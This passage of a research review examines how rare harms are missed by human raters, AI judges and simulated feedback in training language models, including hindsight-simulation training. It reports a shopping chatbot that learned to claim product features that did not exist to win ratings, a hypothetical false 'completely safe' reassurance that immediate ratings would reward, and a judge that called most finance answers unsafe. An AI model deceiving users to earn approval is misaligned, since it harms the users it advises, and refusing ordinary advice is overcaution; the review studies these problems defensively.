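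Both studies that used ratings from everyday use have this problem. BITE's participants could ignore the pop-ups, and they gave a second rating for only 39% of the conversations. Sharma and colleagues warn that people who click the thumbs buttons in Claude may have had more trouble than most users. The mix of feedback can also change over time. As models get better at basic tasks, fewer people complain about simple failures, so troubling personal conversations make up more of the feedback even if they haven't become more common. This may be one reason their share of the thumbs data rose during 2025.

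Random assignment deals with most of these difficulties, so the programming and personal-advice trials are easier to interpret. But in neither did people rate the same answer before and after learning its outcome. An experiment on shopping advice, described in a later section, did collect hindsight ratings under controlled conditions.

### How many hindsight ratings would reveal a rare harm?

None of these studies varied the probability of a rare harm, so they offer some evidence on whether ratings change once people know the outcome, but not on whether people react more strongly to a 5% risk than to a 1% risk, or whether hindsight makes them give rare harms too much or too little weight.

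The personal-advice trial shows one reason why such a test is difficult. To protect participants, Luettgau and colleagues had an automatic filter check every message and replace any that looked harmful. Without it, 22 of the 2,302 participants (about 1%) would have seen at least one potentially harmful message. The filter therefore removed the kind of rare event that matters for the disk question. The researchers also didn't vary how much was at stake, although more than 60% of people said they had followed even the advice that an AI grader classed as high-stakes.

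Another obstacle is the number of ratings required. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives a standard formula for comparisons between two options. To have a 90% chance of detecting a real preference at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs about

n = 2.63/δ²

judgements, where δ is the distance between the true share of votes and 50%. If 56% of people prefer one option, δ is 0.06 and the study needs about 730 judgements. Seeing results doesn't remove the need for large samples. When Lee analysed the votes from BigCodeArena, where people had run the code, 41% of the comparisons between models were within ten percentage points of an even split.

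We can apply this to a rare harm by imagining a safe version of Answer A that is just as fast but never touches the project folder. Each rater tries both commands on their own machine and then votes. Raters who lose nothing can't tell the commands apart and choose at random, while those who lose a folder all vote for the safe one. If the risk is 1%, the dangerous command gets 49.5% of the votes, so δ is 0.005.

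| Risk of losing the folder | Votes for the dangerous command | Ratings needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | About 260 |
| 10% | 45% | About 1,050 |
| 5% | 47.5% | About 4,200 |
| 1% | 49.5% | About 105,000 |
| 0.2% | 49.9% | About 2.6 million |

These figures assume that everyone notices a loss and blames the right command, so real studies would need more.

In the original choice between A and B, more ratings wouldn't help. If every rater follows Answer A and votes on what happens to their own files, 99 in 100 will prefer A, because it saved them an hour. A reward model trained on those votes would score A 4.6 points above B (ln 99), compared with 1.39 when raters only read the answers and one in five thought of the folder. Perfect knowledge of their own outcomes would therefore make the ranking worse. A reader who spots the danger votes against A because of what it could do to anyone who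 uses it, but someone who has used the command without trouble votes only on their own experience.

The result changes if people report how much they gained or lost instead of voting. Ninety-nine people would report a gain of one hour and one would report a net loss of 499 hours. The average would be (99 − 499)/100 = −4 hours, which is the true expected value of Answer A. But this works only if the person with the loss is in the sample and knows what caused it.

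## Do AI judges treat described and sampled risks differently?

AI judges now supply many of the labels that people once gave. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) calls them "the primary way to evaluate safety at scale". A judge that does the arithmetic might avoid the human habit of giving stated rare risks too much weight, but it would also repeat any mistake far more uniformly. If one human rater in five thinks of the project folder in the disk question, 20% of the labels favour Answer B, whereas a single model labelling that comparison repeatedly will favour the same answer nearly every time, even if that answer is wrong.

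### Stated odds and printed histories

The broadest test so far is *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026), which gave 20 language models and 360 people the same three pairs of gambles, once as gains and once as losses.

| First option | Second option | Average payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| 33% chance of 100 | 34% chance of 96 | 33 and 32.64 |
| 80% chance of 5,000 | 3,500 for certain | 4,000 and 3,500 |
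| 10% chance of 7 | 20% chance of 4 | 0.7 and 0.8 |

In one condition, the prompt stated the payoffs and probabilities. In the other, it listed 20 or 100 past payoffs from each option, drawn at random with the same probabilities, and the model chose between the two histories. Ge and colleagues also swapped the order of the options and varied whether they asked for an explanation. This made 324 questions per model, each asked ten times.

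They then measured how closely each model's choices correlated with people's choices, and with those of a hypothetical chooser who always takes the higher expected payoff. The leading models fell into two groups. One group was the reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering: GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The other was GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, which Ge and colleagues call conversational models.

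| | Reasoning models | Conversational models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the expected-payoff chooser | 0.86 to 1 | Below 0.5 | 0.14 |
| Probability weighting, stated odds | 0.81 to 0.84 | 0.80 to 2.17 | 0.79 |
| Probability weighting, histories | 0.99 to 1.00 | 0.72 to 0.98 | 0.92 |
| Decisiveness on gains, stated odds | 815 to 1,000 | 27 to 221 | 96 |
| Decisiveness on gains, histories | 147 to 1,000 | 0.01 to 11 | 7 |

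The last four rows come from fitting a version of prospect theory to the choices. A weighting of 1 means no distortion of probabilities, and a weighting of 0.8 makes a 10% chance count as about 14%. Decisiveness measures how reliably a model picks the option it values more. If payoffs are scaled so that the largest is 1, and one option is worth 0.1 more than the other, a model with a decisiveness of 10 picks the more valuable option 73% of the time, and a model with a decisiveness of 100 picks it practically always.

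All seven models chose less like the expected-payoff chooser when they saw histories instead of stated odds. The change was small for GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, larger for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and very large for the conversational models. People, by contrast, chose more like the expected-payoff chooser when they saw histories.

The four conversational models mostly became erratic when they read histories instead of stated odds, and each model's decisiveness on gains fell at least tenfold. Three of them still appeared to overweight small probabilities when they read histories. GPT-4.1 went from apparent underweighting with stated odds to overweighting with histories, the reverse of the usual human pattern. The models therefore don't clearly show the human description-experience gap.

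The weights are also unreliable. GPT-5.1's estimate for stated odds is 0.81, which falls outside its own 95% confidence interval of 1.14 to 1.22. When a model answers a handful of questions almost identically every time, very different weights can predict the same answers. The correlations are more reliable, but they pool all three pairs of gambles, and the rarest event in any of them has a probability of 10%.

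Sampling error could also make a model choose differently in the two formats, even if it averaged the numbers perfectly and weighted nothing differently. The first pair's averages differ by only 0.36, so the better gamble has the higher average in only about half of 20-payoff histories.

Ge and colleagues trace the division between the groups to training in mathematical reasoning. Among models with published weights, the maths-trained version of Qwen2.5-7B chose much more like the expected-payoff chooser than the conversational version did. They also tested the Olmo 3 family after each stage of training and found that direct preference optimization, the stage that uses preference labels, made no systematic difference to the fitted weights or decisiveness. However, the effect of maths training didn't always extend to histories, since most of the smaller open reasoning models changed their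 choices considerably when the format changed.

*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) also reports that models choose more rationally when they can reason before answering. But models told to feel mild fear never gambled, so instructions could easily make an AI judge more cautious than the odds justify.

### Learning from feedback, round by round

The histories above listed payoffs that someone else had drawn. In *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, Horowitz and Plonsky (2025) instead had models make 100 choices in a row and, after each one, told them both options' payoffs. They tested two small models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, alongside 110 people. Some runs were one long chat, while in others the prompt repeated the full record before every choice.

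Two of their four tasks involved rare events. In each, the safe option always paid zero.

| Risky option | GPT-4o mini, record reprinted | GPT-4o mini, chat | Gemini, record reprinted | Gemini, chat | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usually wins 1, loses 10 in 10% of rounds | 90% | 82% | 74% | 85% | 71% |
| Usually loses 1, wins 10 in 10% of rounds | 33% | 49% | 16% | 14% | 28% |

The percentages show how often each group took the risk. The first gamble resembles Answer A, with frequent small gains and an occasional large loss. Every group took it more than half the time, even though it loses an average of 0.1 points per round, and took the second less than half the time, even though it gains an average of 0.1. Both people and models therefore chose as if they underweighted the rare event.

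The models and people seem to have reached similar results in different ways. Across all four tasks, between 78% and 91% of the models' choices matched a simple rule of picking whatever paid more in the last round, compared with 67% of people's choices. In the first gamble, the risky option pays more in 90% of rounds, so following the rule means choosing it 90% of the time. After a loss of 10 points, the models mostly avoided the risky option for one round and then went back to it. People were least sensitive to the loss three rounds later and then gradually became more wary, which fits the search for patterns that Szollosi and colleagues described.

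The models with the reprinted record had all the information they needed to compare the two averages. But in the tasks with rare events, they picked the option with the higher average so far only 52–56% of the time, little better than chance.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, got much better results with the Iowa Gambling Task, in which players choose repeatedly from four decks of cards. Two decks give large rewards but lose in the long run because of heavy penalties, and the other two give smaller rewards but come out ahead. Five models, including GPT-4o, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, played 80 rounds, and all of them outscored a group of 120 people, by margins ranging from 1.1 standard deviations for GPT-4o to 2.5 for DeepSeek-R1.

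The two studies don't necessarily contradict each other. Horowitz and Plonsky demanded a one-letter answer, while Li and colleagues asked the models to give their reasons first. Li and colleagues also used mostly larger models, reprinted the earlier rounds, and told players that some decks were worse than others and that they should avoid the worst. Any of these could explain the better scores. (People got the same hint, but no reprinted record of every round.)

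A good score on the Iowa task also doesn't require a player to weigh rare events correctly, because the good and bad pairs of decks each include one with frequent penalties and one with infrequent ones. The choice between the two good decks is more informative, because they pay the same in the long run but one has rarer penalties. In the last ten rounds, Claude 3.5 Sonnet took that deck 88% of the time, as we'd expect if it gave rare losses too little weight. But o4-mini took it only 15% of the time and mostly chose the other good deck, so the models didn't share a bias.

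Li and colleagues also tested stated odds. A coin was hidden in one of ten red or blue boxes, and players bet between 5% and 95% of their points on the colour of the box. The models almost always picked the more common colour. The fitted parameters suggest that the models exaggerated the probability of the likelier outcome more than people did. But always picking the more common colour is the best policy, and a player who follows it will appear to distort probabilities badly.

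o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 bet about 90% of their points even when only six boxes in ten were the colour they had chosen. That is close to the bet with the highest expected score, but it carries a 40% chance of losing nearly everything. People bet about a quarter of their points at such odds. A user who would be badly set back by losing three months of work might prefer a judge that is as cautious as people are.

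### A history in a prompt is a description

None of these models experienced a risk as Camilleri and Newell's participants did when every draw cost them money. A printed history is a text that describes a sample. The model doesn't have to decide when to stop sampling or remember earlier draws, and as far as anyone knows it has nothing to lose. Ge and colleagues therefore call their result a description-history gap. Horowitz and Plonsky's task is closer to experience because each choice affected the score, but the feedback still reached the model as text.

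These studies therefore show how models respond to two formats of written information. The format still matters for training, because a developer might give an AI judge a log of what happened when people used an answer. Judging by these results, a strong reasoning model would probably average the log sensibly, while a weaker model might follow the last entry or choose erratically. But even a model that averages well can miss a rare loss if the log is too short to include one. A log of 100 runs of Answer A, the longest history Ge and colleagues used, has a 37% chance of containing no lost folder.

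When the odds are stated, a reasoning model could plausibly correct a human error. Suppose Answer A comes with a warning of a one-in-1,000 chance of losing 500 hours. Even counting that risk, it gains half an hour per use on average, but a person who overweights stated risks as much as prospect theory predicts would still reject it. An AI judge that calculates expected value would accept it.

Nobody seems to have tried this with real answers. The newest models in the three gambling studies, such as GPT-5.1, are about a year old, and later models are probably at least as good at the arithmetic.

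### Risks that the answer leaves out

A gamble's description lists every possible outcome, but Answer A doesn't mention the project folder, and a judge can't account for a risk it hasn't identified.

The closest test uses medical notes. Some doctors rely on AI systems that listen to a consultation and write it up, and developers use AI judges to compare the notes with the transcripts. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) made pairs of notes that differed by one planted error. The error was a missing fact, such as a drug allergy, in 293 pairs and an added or altered statement in the other 202.

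The researchers tested eight versions of a judge and counted how often each scored the flawed note below the correct one, with ties counting as half. The versions did so for 79–94% of the added or altered statements but only 50–63% of the omissions, where guessing would give 50%. When the judge was given a single note, as it would be in practice, the best version that kept false alarms below 10% flagged 8.3% of the notes with omissions and 6.5% of the correct ones. Asking the judge to check for completeness mostly made it flag more notes, both correct ones and those with omissions.

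The model did better when it was told to list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. Given a prompt of this kind and room to reason, it still caught only 36.9% of the omissions, with 6.2% false alarms. People may not do much better. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages caught only a quarter to a third of planted errors, though they missed omissions and false statements about equally often.

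The disk question is harder in one respect. The transcript contained the missing fact, but nothing in the disk question mentions the folder, so the judge would have to list the dangers itself. A capable model may well know that clean-up commands can delete the wrong files, but Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, found that models are much better at deciding whether an item belongs on a list than at writing the complete list.

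Reasoning closed that gap almost entirely for GPT-5.1 when a simple rule defined the list, such as all the words with a double letter. It didn't help GPT-5.1 write tests for computer code, where no such rule exists, and listing the dangers of a command seems more like writing tests. Having a model review the finished list is also a weak safeguard. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, models caught wrongly added items six to seven times as often as missing ones. After subtracting false alarms, the detection rates were 30% for added items and 9% for missing ones.

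These results suggest that developers should not rely on the judge to think of the dangers itself. They could give it a list of known dangers, with rates from incident reports where possible, and have it check each answer against the list. The rates would give the judge stated probabilities, which reasoning models handle best.

But the judge might not use the number. Alloula and colleagues tested 13 judges and found that they rarely changed their safety verdicts when new information conflicted with their existing views. Judges also start from different views. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six models assess answers on subjects such as finance. Claude Haiku 4.5 called most of the answers unsafe on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice, while the other five were more lenient.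 A judge with a similarly fixed view of commands that delete files might reject Answer A even when told that the risk is one in 10,000. Neither study varied the probability of harm, so it is unknown how much a stated rate would affect such a judge's verdict.

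## Does simulated experience improve people's judgement of risk?

Developers could let a rater draw simulated outcomes of an answer instead of telling the rater how often it goes wrong. Researchers have tried this mainly with investments. Drawing simulated returns can improve people's estimates of fairly common outcomes, but it has worked less well for rare disasters. In a large experiment that included a rare crash, a short written description made people more cautious than any simulator did.

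### Drawing returns before investing

Kaufmann, Weber and Haisley (2013), in *The Role of Experience Sampling and Graphical Displays*, compared four ways of explaining a risky fund: figures, a graph, drawing possible returns one at a time, and a "risk tool" that combined these. People using the tool chose how much to put in the fund, drew as many returns as they liked (only 14.5 on average), and then watched the computer add more draws to a graph at increasing speed. Hertwig and Wulff report that people who sampled returns in this way invested more in the fund than people who read the figures. The people who sampled were also more accurate about the fund's average return and its chance of a loss.

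Bradbury, Hens and Zeisberger (2015), in *Improving Investment Decisions with Simulated Experience*, had every participant take the same number of draws. In their main experiment, 105 students in Zurich first read a description of a stock index that gave its average yearly return (8.2%), its standard deviation (18%) and the ranges that covered 50%, 90% and 95% of cases. The students invested 20 Swiss francs in one of five products, which ranged from a guaranteed return of 3.6% to the index itself. They then drew 30 returns from the index and 20 from each product, and chose again. One of the two choices, picked at random, counted for real money.

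The students estimated several probabilities after reading the description, and again after the 30 draws from the index.

| Result after one year | True probability | Median estimate after reading | Median estimate after 30 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any loss | 23.3% | 35% | 25% |
| Loss of more than 10% | 16.7% | 20% | 15% |
| Loss of more than 20% | 9.4% | 10% | 5% |
| Gain of more than 10% | 50.2% | 23% | 30% |
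| Gain of more than 20% | 25.6% | 10% | 15% |

The draws corrected the students' exaggerated estimates of an ordinary loss. But the median estimate for the largest losses started out about right and fell to roughly half the true figure. The average error on that question still shrank, from 8.6 percentage points to 6.0, presumably because fewer students made wild guesses. Sampling error could explain much of the fall in the median. With 30 draws, about 45% of students would see two or fewer of these losses, a rate of at most 7%, so a little rounding down would be enough to bring the median to 5%.

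Some of the improvement on the other questions may have come from extra information rather than the experience of drawing. If returns had followed a bell curve with the stated average and standard deviation, the chance of a loss would have been 32%, so 35% was a reasonable estimate for someone who had only read the description. Bradbury and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with 80 students who also saw a detailed bar chart of the returns before drawing any. The average estimates for all five questions still improved after the draws.

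Simulation has also helped people in other kinds of task. Soyer's *Experiencing Simulated Outcomes* reports two experiments, one with seven well-known probability problems and another in which people used a statistical analysis to make investment decisions. Even people with little knowledge of statistics gave accurate answers after watching simulated outcomes one by one. Wegwarth and colleagues found in a 2022 randomised trial that simulation helped people judge the risks of strong opioids more precisely.

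Hogarth and Soyer (2011), in *Sequentially Simulated Outcomes*, compare "kind" experience with "nontransparent" description, so their comparison depends on how easy the description is to understand. Experience is kind when what people see represents the risk well, and wicked when it misleads them. Thirty draws are kind for a 23% risk but wicked for a 1% risk, because 74% of people would never see the rarer event.

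### Do better estimates lead to better choices?

After the draws, 35.2% of the students in Bradbury and colleagues' main experiment switched to a riskier product and 16.2% to a safer one. The students' average rating of how well informed they felt rose from 4.24 to 4.59 on a six-point scale, and they were no less satisfied when they saw their actual returns. Their choices had no clear connection with the returns they had drawn, so the students weren't simply reacting to a lucky run.

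It is hard to say whether the riskier choices were better. Bradbury and colleagues consider them better informed, because many students had overestimated the chance of a loss. But the typical student also came to underestimate the chance of a large loss, which is a bad reason to take more risk. The experiment can't show which change mattered more.

The effect of simulated experience on behaviour may not last. *How Persistent are the Effects of Experience Sampling on Investor Behavior?* (Bradbury, Hens and Zeisberger, 2017) reports that simulations seemed to change how people perceived risk in the short term but not how they invested over longer periods.

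### A test with a rare crash

Researchers later tested their own versions of Kaufmann, Weber and Haisley's four formats in four experiments with 3,804 people in the UK. Participants divided their money between a safe deposit and a stock over 20 rounds. When the stock had ordinary ups and downs and a higher average return than the deposit, the format had no clear effect on how much people invested in the stock, which was about half their money, or on their estimates of the chance of a loss.

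The researchers couldn't explain why the earlier benefits had disappeared. Their participants were broadly similar to the earlier ones and earned similar amounts. They faced 20 decisions instead of one, but there was no effect on the first decision either. Another possibility is that the returns looked less tempting because the experiment gave them by quarter instead of by year.

In one of the four experiments, with 1,546 people, the stock also had a 2% chance each round of losing about 70% of its value. This made the deposit slightly better on average. Some participants had invested for 20 rounds before they saw any of the formats.

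| Format | Share invested in the stock, no earlier rounds | Share invested in the stock, after 20 earlier rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Written description | 47% | 40% |
| Drawing returns one at a time | 52% | 54% |
| Graph of possible returns | 53% | 49% |
| Risk tool | 56% | 48% |

People who read the description invested least in the stock, although the text apparently never mentioned a crash. It gave the stock's average return, its standard deviation and some likely ranges. For someone who split £100 evenly, the range covering 95 cases in 100 ran from about £92 to £109, whereas a crash would have left them with about £65. But readers could see that £100 would grow to £115.43 on average in the stock and to £117.91 in the deposit. The averages already included the crash, so readers didn't need to notice it or decide how much weight to give it.

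For the disk question, the equivalent would be to tell raters that users of Answer A, the quick command, lose four hours on average. This may not be enough by itself. People who read the averages still put nearly half their money in the worse investment, and they were no better than the others at estimating the chance of a loss. The description therefore changed what people did without clearly improving their understanding.

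### When a warning contradicts experience

A system administrator who has run a command 50 times without trouble might then read that it has a 1% chance of destroying files. The research that Hertwig and Wulff review suggests that people in this situation usually give more weight to their experience than to the warning. In experiments by Barron, Leider and Stack, people were more likely to ignore a warning if they read it after a series of safe outcomes than if they read it before they began. An early warning can also have less effect as safe outcomes accumulate. A separate analysis examined 14 well-known patterns in how people choose between described options. Most of these patterns disappeared or reversed after people had made a few choices with feedback, even though the full description was still available.

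People don't always ignore a description that comes after simulated experience. Bradbury and colleagues had 69 students draw returns first and then read the description. About a third changed their product after reading it, but they were about as likely to choose a safer one as a riskier one. In a similar experiment with 48 students, reading the description after the draws made them feel less informed and less confident.

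Developers who want to use both should therefore probably state the risk before showing any simulated outcomes. That may not fully protect against complacency. The students in the main experiment had read the description first, and their median estimate for a large loss still fell by half after 30 draws. (The description gave them ranges of returns, though, not the probability of that particular loss.)

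Experience can also make people too cautious. Hertwig and Wulff describe the "hot-stove effect", named after a cat that burns itself once and then avoids every stove, hot or cold. Someone who avoids an option after one bad result never gets the safe results that would correct their impression. They cite a study of young drivers in which risky driving fell after a severe collision, stayed lower for at least two months, and partly returned in the third. A rater whose short simulation happens to include the lost folder might react the same way and reject a command whose risk is worth taking.

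### One option described, the other sampled

A rater might also see simulated outcomes for one answer but only a stated risk for the other. If people overweighted the stated risk and underweighted the simulated one, the comparison would be unfair to the answer with the stated risk.

Tiede, Gaissmaier and Pachur (2025), in *Is There a Description–Experience Gap in Choices*, tested this with gambles. They assigned people to choose between two described options, two sampled options, or one of each, first with 219 students in Germany and then with 248 people online in the United States. In the mixed group, it made no significant difference whether the option with the rarest event was described or sampled. In the first experiment, choices were consistent with overweighting that event 51% of the time when it was described and 53% when it was sampled. In the second, both figures were 53%. People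 also showed no general preference for described or sampled options.

Tiede and colleagues think people convert the two kinds of information into a common form to compare them. The probability weights from the first experiment fit this idea. A 10% chance counted as about 14% when people had read about both options, 18% when they had sampled both, and 16% in the mixed group. These weights are measured against the frequencies people had seen, not the true probabilities. Two earlier studies that measured weights this way also found more overweighting after sampling than after reading. The second experiment supports the idea less clearly, because the weight in the mixed group was the same as in the group that had only read descriptions.

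This is encouraging for side-by-side ratings, but people in the mixed groups typically took 15 to 19 draws from the sampled option. In computer simulations by Tiede and colleagues, the gap between described and sampled options was 1.5 percentage points with 20 draws and 4.9 with five. They note that the gap does appear when people put a price on one option at a time, so scores for single answers may be more vulnerable to it than comparisons.

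### Counts and fact boxes

Developers can also improve the description itself, for example by replacing percentages with natural frequencies, which are counts of cases such as "10 in 1,000". Counts are particularly useful when people have to combine several probabilities. Suppose a command endangers a project folder on 1% of machines, and a safety check raises an alarm on 90% of those machines and on 10% of the others. These percentages make it hard to see how likely an alarm is to be real. In counts, 10 machines in 1,000 are in danger and nine of them set off the alarm, as do 99 of the 990 safe ones, so only nine of the 108 alarms, or about 8%, are real.

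Hertwig and Wulff regard description and experience as two ends of a continuum, with natural frequencies closer to experience than probabilities are. This might help explain why Viúdez and colleagues found a smaller description-experience gap with formats such as "2 tickets in 10".

A fact box is a short table that uses such counts to show the benefits and harms of each option for the same number of people. For example, doctors can use one to explain what happens to children with an ear infection who take antibiotics and to those who take a placebo. A fact box for the disk question might look like this.

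| Out of 1,000 users | Answer A (quick command) | Answer B (sorting by hand) |
|---|---|---|
| Save an hour | 1,000 | 0 |
| Lose 500 hours of work | 10 | 0 |
| Total hours gained or lost | −4,000 | 0 |

The last row, which isn't standard in a fact box, gives raters the kind of information that seems to have helped readers in the crash experiment.

Showing the risks of both options may also keep people from focusing on the risks of only one. Hertwig and Wulff use the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella as an example. Parents who read only that 2 to 16 vaccinated children in 10,000 have a seizure with fever may give this risk too much weight and refuse the vaccine. A fuller table would also show the risk from rubella between the 12th and 18th weeks of pregnancy, when the virus harms 320 to 1,800 unborn children for every 10,000 unvaccinated people exposed to it, compared with 3 to 54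 for every 10,000 vaccinated people. If parents give too much weight to both risks, the comparison no longer unfairly favours refusing the vaccine. This is a prediction from the gamble research, not a trial result.

### Can simulation convey a rare disaster?

Simulated draws could make raters complacent, because a long run of safe outcomes feels like evidence that nothing will go wrong. Showing more draws is one solution, but the number needed soon becomes impractical. Hertwig and Wulff calculate that if a vaccine causes a seizure in two children out of 10,000, a doctor would have to give 3,466 injections to have an even chance of seeing one, and 23,024 to be 99% sure. A computer can run through that many cases quickly, but a 2% risk is only a small bar on a graph of many outcomes. The risk tool in the crash experiment had a fast mode, and its users still put 56% of their money in the stock.

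Developers could instead make the sample match the true frequency, for instance by showing 100 runs of Answer A in which exactly one destroys the folder. This prevents sampling error, but in experiments, accurate samples have generally reduced the description-experience gap without removing it. A matched sample for a risk of one in 10,000 would also need at least 10,000 runs.

A tiny probability can sometimes be built from larger ones that people can experience. Abel, Cole and Zia used dice to teach people about the South African National Lottery, where the chance of winning is about one in ten million, roughly the chance of rolling nine sixes with nine dice. People can quickly find out how hard it is to roll even three or four sixes. This suits a lottery, because someone who concludes that they will never win is nearly right and saves the price of a ticket. Someone who concludes that Answer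 A will never delete their files is also nearly right about any single use, but the mistake loses them an average of five hours per use.

Simulation may be more useful for showing what a rare harm is like than for showing how often it happens. Hertwig and Wulff suggest that an earthquake simulator might convey the force and speed of a real earthquake better than a description, and it lets people practise what to do. A developer could similarly show a rater one simulated case in which a user discovers that three months of work are gone, and give a count of how often this happens. The rater would need to know that the developer chose this case deliberately, or it might make the harm seem common.

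No experiment has established where one format should replace another, but these results suggest a rough guide.

| Probability of harm | Chance of missing it in 30 draws | Suggested format |
|---|---|---|
| 20% or more | 0.1% or less | Simulated draws |
| About 10% | 4% | Simulated draws, after a stated count |
| 1% to 5% | 21% to 74% | A count and the average result, perhaps with a matched sample of at least 100 runs |
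| 0.1% or less | 97% or more | A count and the average result, with a simulated case only to show what the harm is like |

The average result matters most for the smallest risks, because people who see only a count may still be frightened away from a risk worth taking, such as a one-in-10,000 chance of losing the folder.

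## Can raters be shown simulated consequences during training?

Developers can have a model simulate what happens to the user and ask for a rating afterwards, instead of waiting for Answer A, the quick command, to delete somebody's project folder. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, call this Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation. It greatly improved a chatbot that gave shopping advice, where bad outcomes were common. It would probably fail on the disk question, because almost every simulated user of Answer A would be happy with it.

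### How hindsight simulation works

In the main experiment, a chatbot advises a customer who is choosing between three products, such as televisions. The chatbot has a table with the price and eight features of each product. The customer can't see the features and has one firm requirement, such as 8K resolution. Each training example takes five steps.

1. The chatbot answers the customer's questions about the products.
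2. A language model playing the customer thinks over the conversation, then buys one of the products or nothing.
3. A simulator, which the paper calls a world model, works out what happens next. The television might turn out not to have 8K resolution, for instance.
4. The simulated customer, who has gone through this with the chatbots of two different shops, says which shop gave the better service.
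5. The developers train the chatbot on these preferences, as in ordinary RLHF.

The version of RLHF that Liang and colleagues used for comparison leaves out step 3, so the customer judges the service before learning whether the product was right.

The researchers collected 11,000 comparisons for each kind of advice, all from a language model, Llama-3.1-70B. People tested only the finished chatbots. To check that the model was a fair substitute, the researchers had 30 people judge each of ten scenarios. The model agreed with the majority in all ten, and its purchases matched people's 95% of the time. That is reassuring, but ten matches out of ten are compatible with a true agreement rate of only 70%. Using the majority judgment also hides the few people who notice something the others miss, who matter most for the disk question.

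### Foresight value and hindsight value

The theory starts from the user's utility, U, which is the sum of the rewards the user receives after the conversation, with later rewards counting for somewhat less. Someone who gives an immediate rating has to guess U. Liang and colleagues define two averages:

Foresight value = the average of U, given what the person believes about the world after the conversation

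Hindsight value = the average of U, given the simulator's model of the world

For the disk question, we can measure U in hours. A rater who hasn't thought of the project folder gives Answer A a foresight value of +1. If the simulator deletes the folder in 1% of runs, A's hindsight value is −4. Answer B, sorting the files by hand, has a value of zero in both foresight and hindsight.

Suppose the assistant adds "This command is completely safe" to Answer A. A wary rater who had estimated the risk at 1% may now estimate it at zero, which raises the foresight value from −4 to +1. Training on immediate ratings therefore rewards the false sentence. With simulated hindsight, the sentence can still persuade the user to run the command, but it doesn't protect the folder, so it doesn't raise the score. It may lower the score, because more simulated users run the command and lose their work.

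This holds even if the simulator is inaccurate. If it estimates the risk at 0.5%, A's hindsight value is −1.5 hours, which is wrong by 2.5 hours. But the reassuring sentence doesn't change that error, so the assistant gains nothing by adding it.

### Where the argument could fail

Showing raters simulated consequences removes the incentive to mislead them, but training can still favour whatever the simulator overrates. If the simulator contains no project folders, A's hindsight value is +1 and training favours A without any deception. Training also favours A whenever the simulated risk is below 0.2%, the risk at which A and B are equally good.

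Developers must also keep the answer's persuasive language from influencing the simulator. This is easy in the shop example, where they can tell the simulator which product the customer bought and leave out the conversation. It is harder for the disk question, because the simulator needs the command in Answer A to predict what it does. If the prompt also includes "This command is completely safe", that sentence may influence the simulated outcome. Developers could reduce this problem by giving the simulator only the command.

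Raters see the conversation as well as the outcome, so an answer can affect how they explain the outcome. If Answer A mentions that old drives often lose folders, a rater who learns that the folder is gone may blame the drive. Sharma and colleagues found something similar among real users, who kept rating conversations highly after acting on false beliefs that the AI had confirmed. A simulated outcome should therefore state both the loss and its cause.

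Simulated users also need to behave like real ones. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) cites evidence that simulated users are too cooperative and often know too much. Suppose nine in ten simulated users back up the project folder before running the command, but real users never do. The simulated risk then falls from 1% to 0.1%, A's hindsight value rises to +0.5, and training favours the wrong answer.

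Finally, the simulation has to run for long enough. Liang and colleagues prove that if it covers N steps after the conversation, the part it leaves out can change the difference in utility between two outcomes by at most

γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min)/(1 − γ)

Here γ is the weight of each step relative to the one before, and r_max and r_min are the largest and smallest rewards possible in one step. If γ is 0.9 and rewards range from 0 to 1, the limit is 9 points with no simulation, 3.1 points after 10 steps and 0.05 points after 50. This is a good reason to continue the simulation after the disk has free space, since the user may not miss the folder until the following week. But the theorem concerns the length of each simulation, and it also takes many simulations for a rare loss to appear.

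### Results with simulated customers

Liang and colleagues scored each purchase by its true utility. A product without the required feature scores −1 and buying nothing scores 0. A suitable product scores the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so the best possible score is 1. The table gives results for one small model, Llama-2-7B, with satisfaction on a scale from −1 to 1.

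| Training method | Feedback | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct preference optimization | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| Direct preference optimization | Hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| Reward model and reinforcement learning | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Reward model and reinforcement learning | Hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Reward model and reinforcement learning | Hindsight, weaker simulator | 0.49 | 0.12 |

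A true utility of −0.71 means at least 71% of the simulated customers bought something that lacked the feature they needed, yet they were almost perfectly satisfied with the service. The chatbot had learned to claim features that products didn't have. Training on hindsight feedback made it more truthful and raised customers' average utility above zero.

In the last row, the small chatbot model acted as its own simulator. This reduced true utility only slightly, which supports the claim that an imperfect simulator can still be useful. However, the experiment didn't test a simulator that consistently misses one kind of harm.

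The pattern was similar for restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses. It also extended a little beyond advice. After a Llama-3-8B model trained only on shopping conversations with immediate feedback, its accuracy at recognising made-up answers to general questions fell from 57% to 50%. With hindsight feedback, it was 58%.

Hindsight training could still leave customers unaware of a better option. In one example, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot recommended one for $950 and didn't mention another for $770 that also had them. The customer would have learned that the expensive dishwasher had adjustable racks, but had no way of discovering the cheaper one. The researchers score this purchase at 770/950, or 0.81. Liang and colleagues also tried "oracle" hindsight, which gives the customer full information. This brought satisfaction and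 utility closer together, but real developers will rarely have that information.

### The study of 200 people

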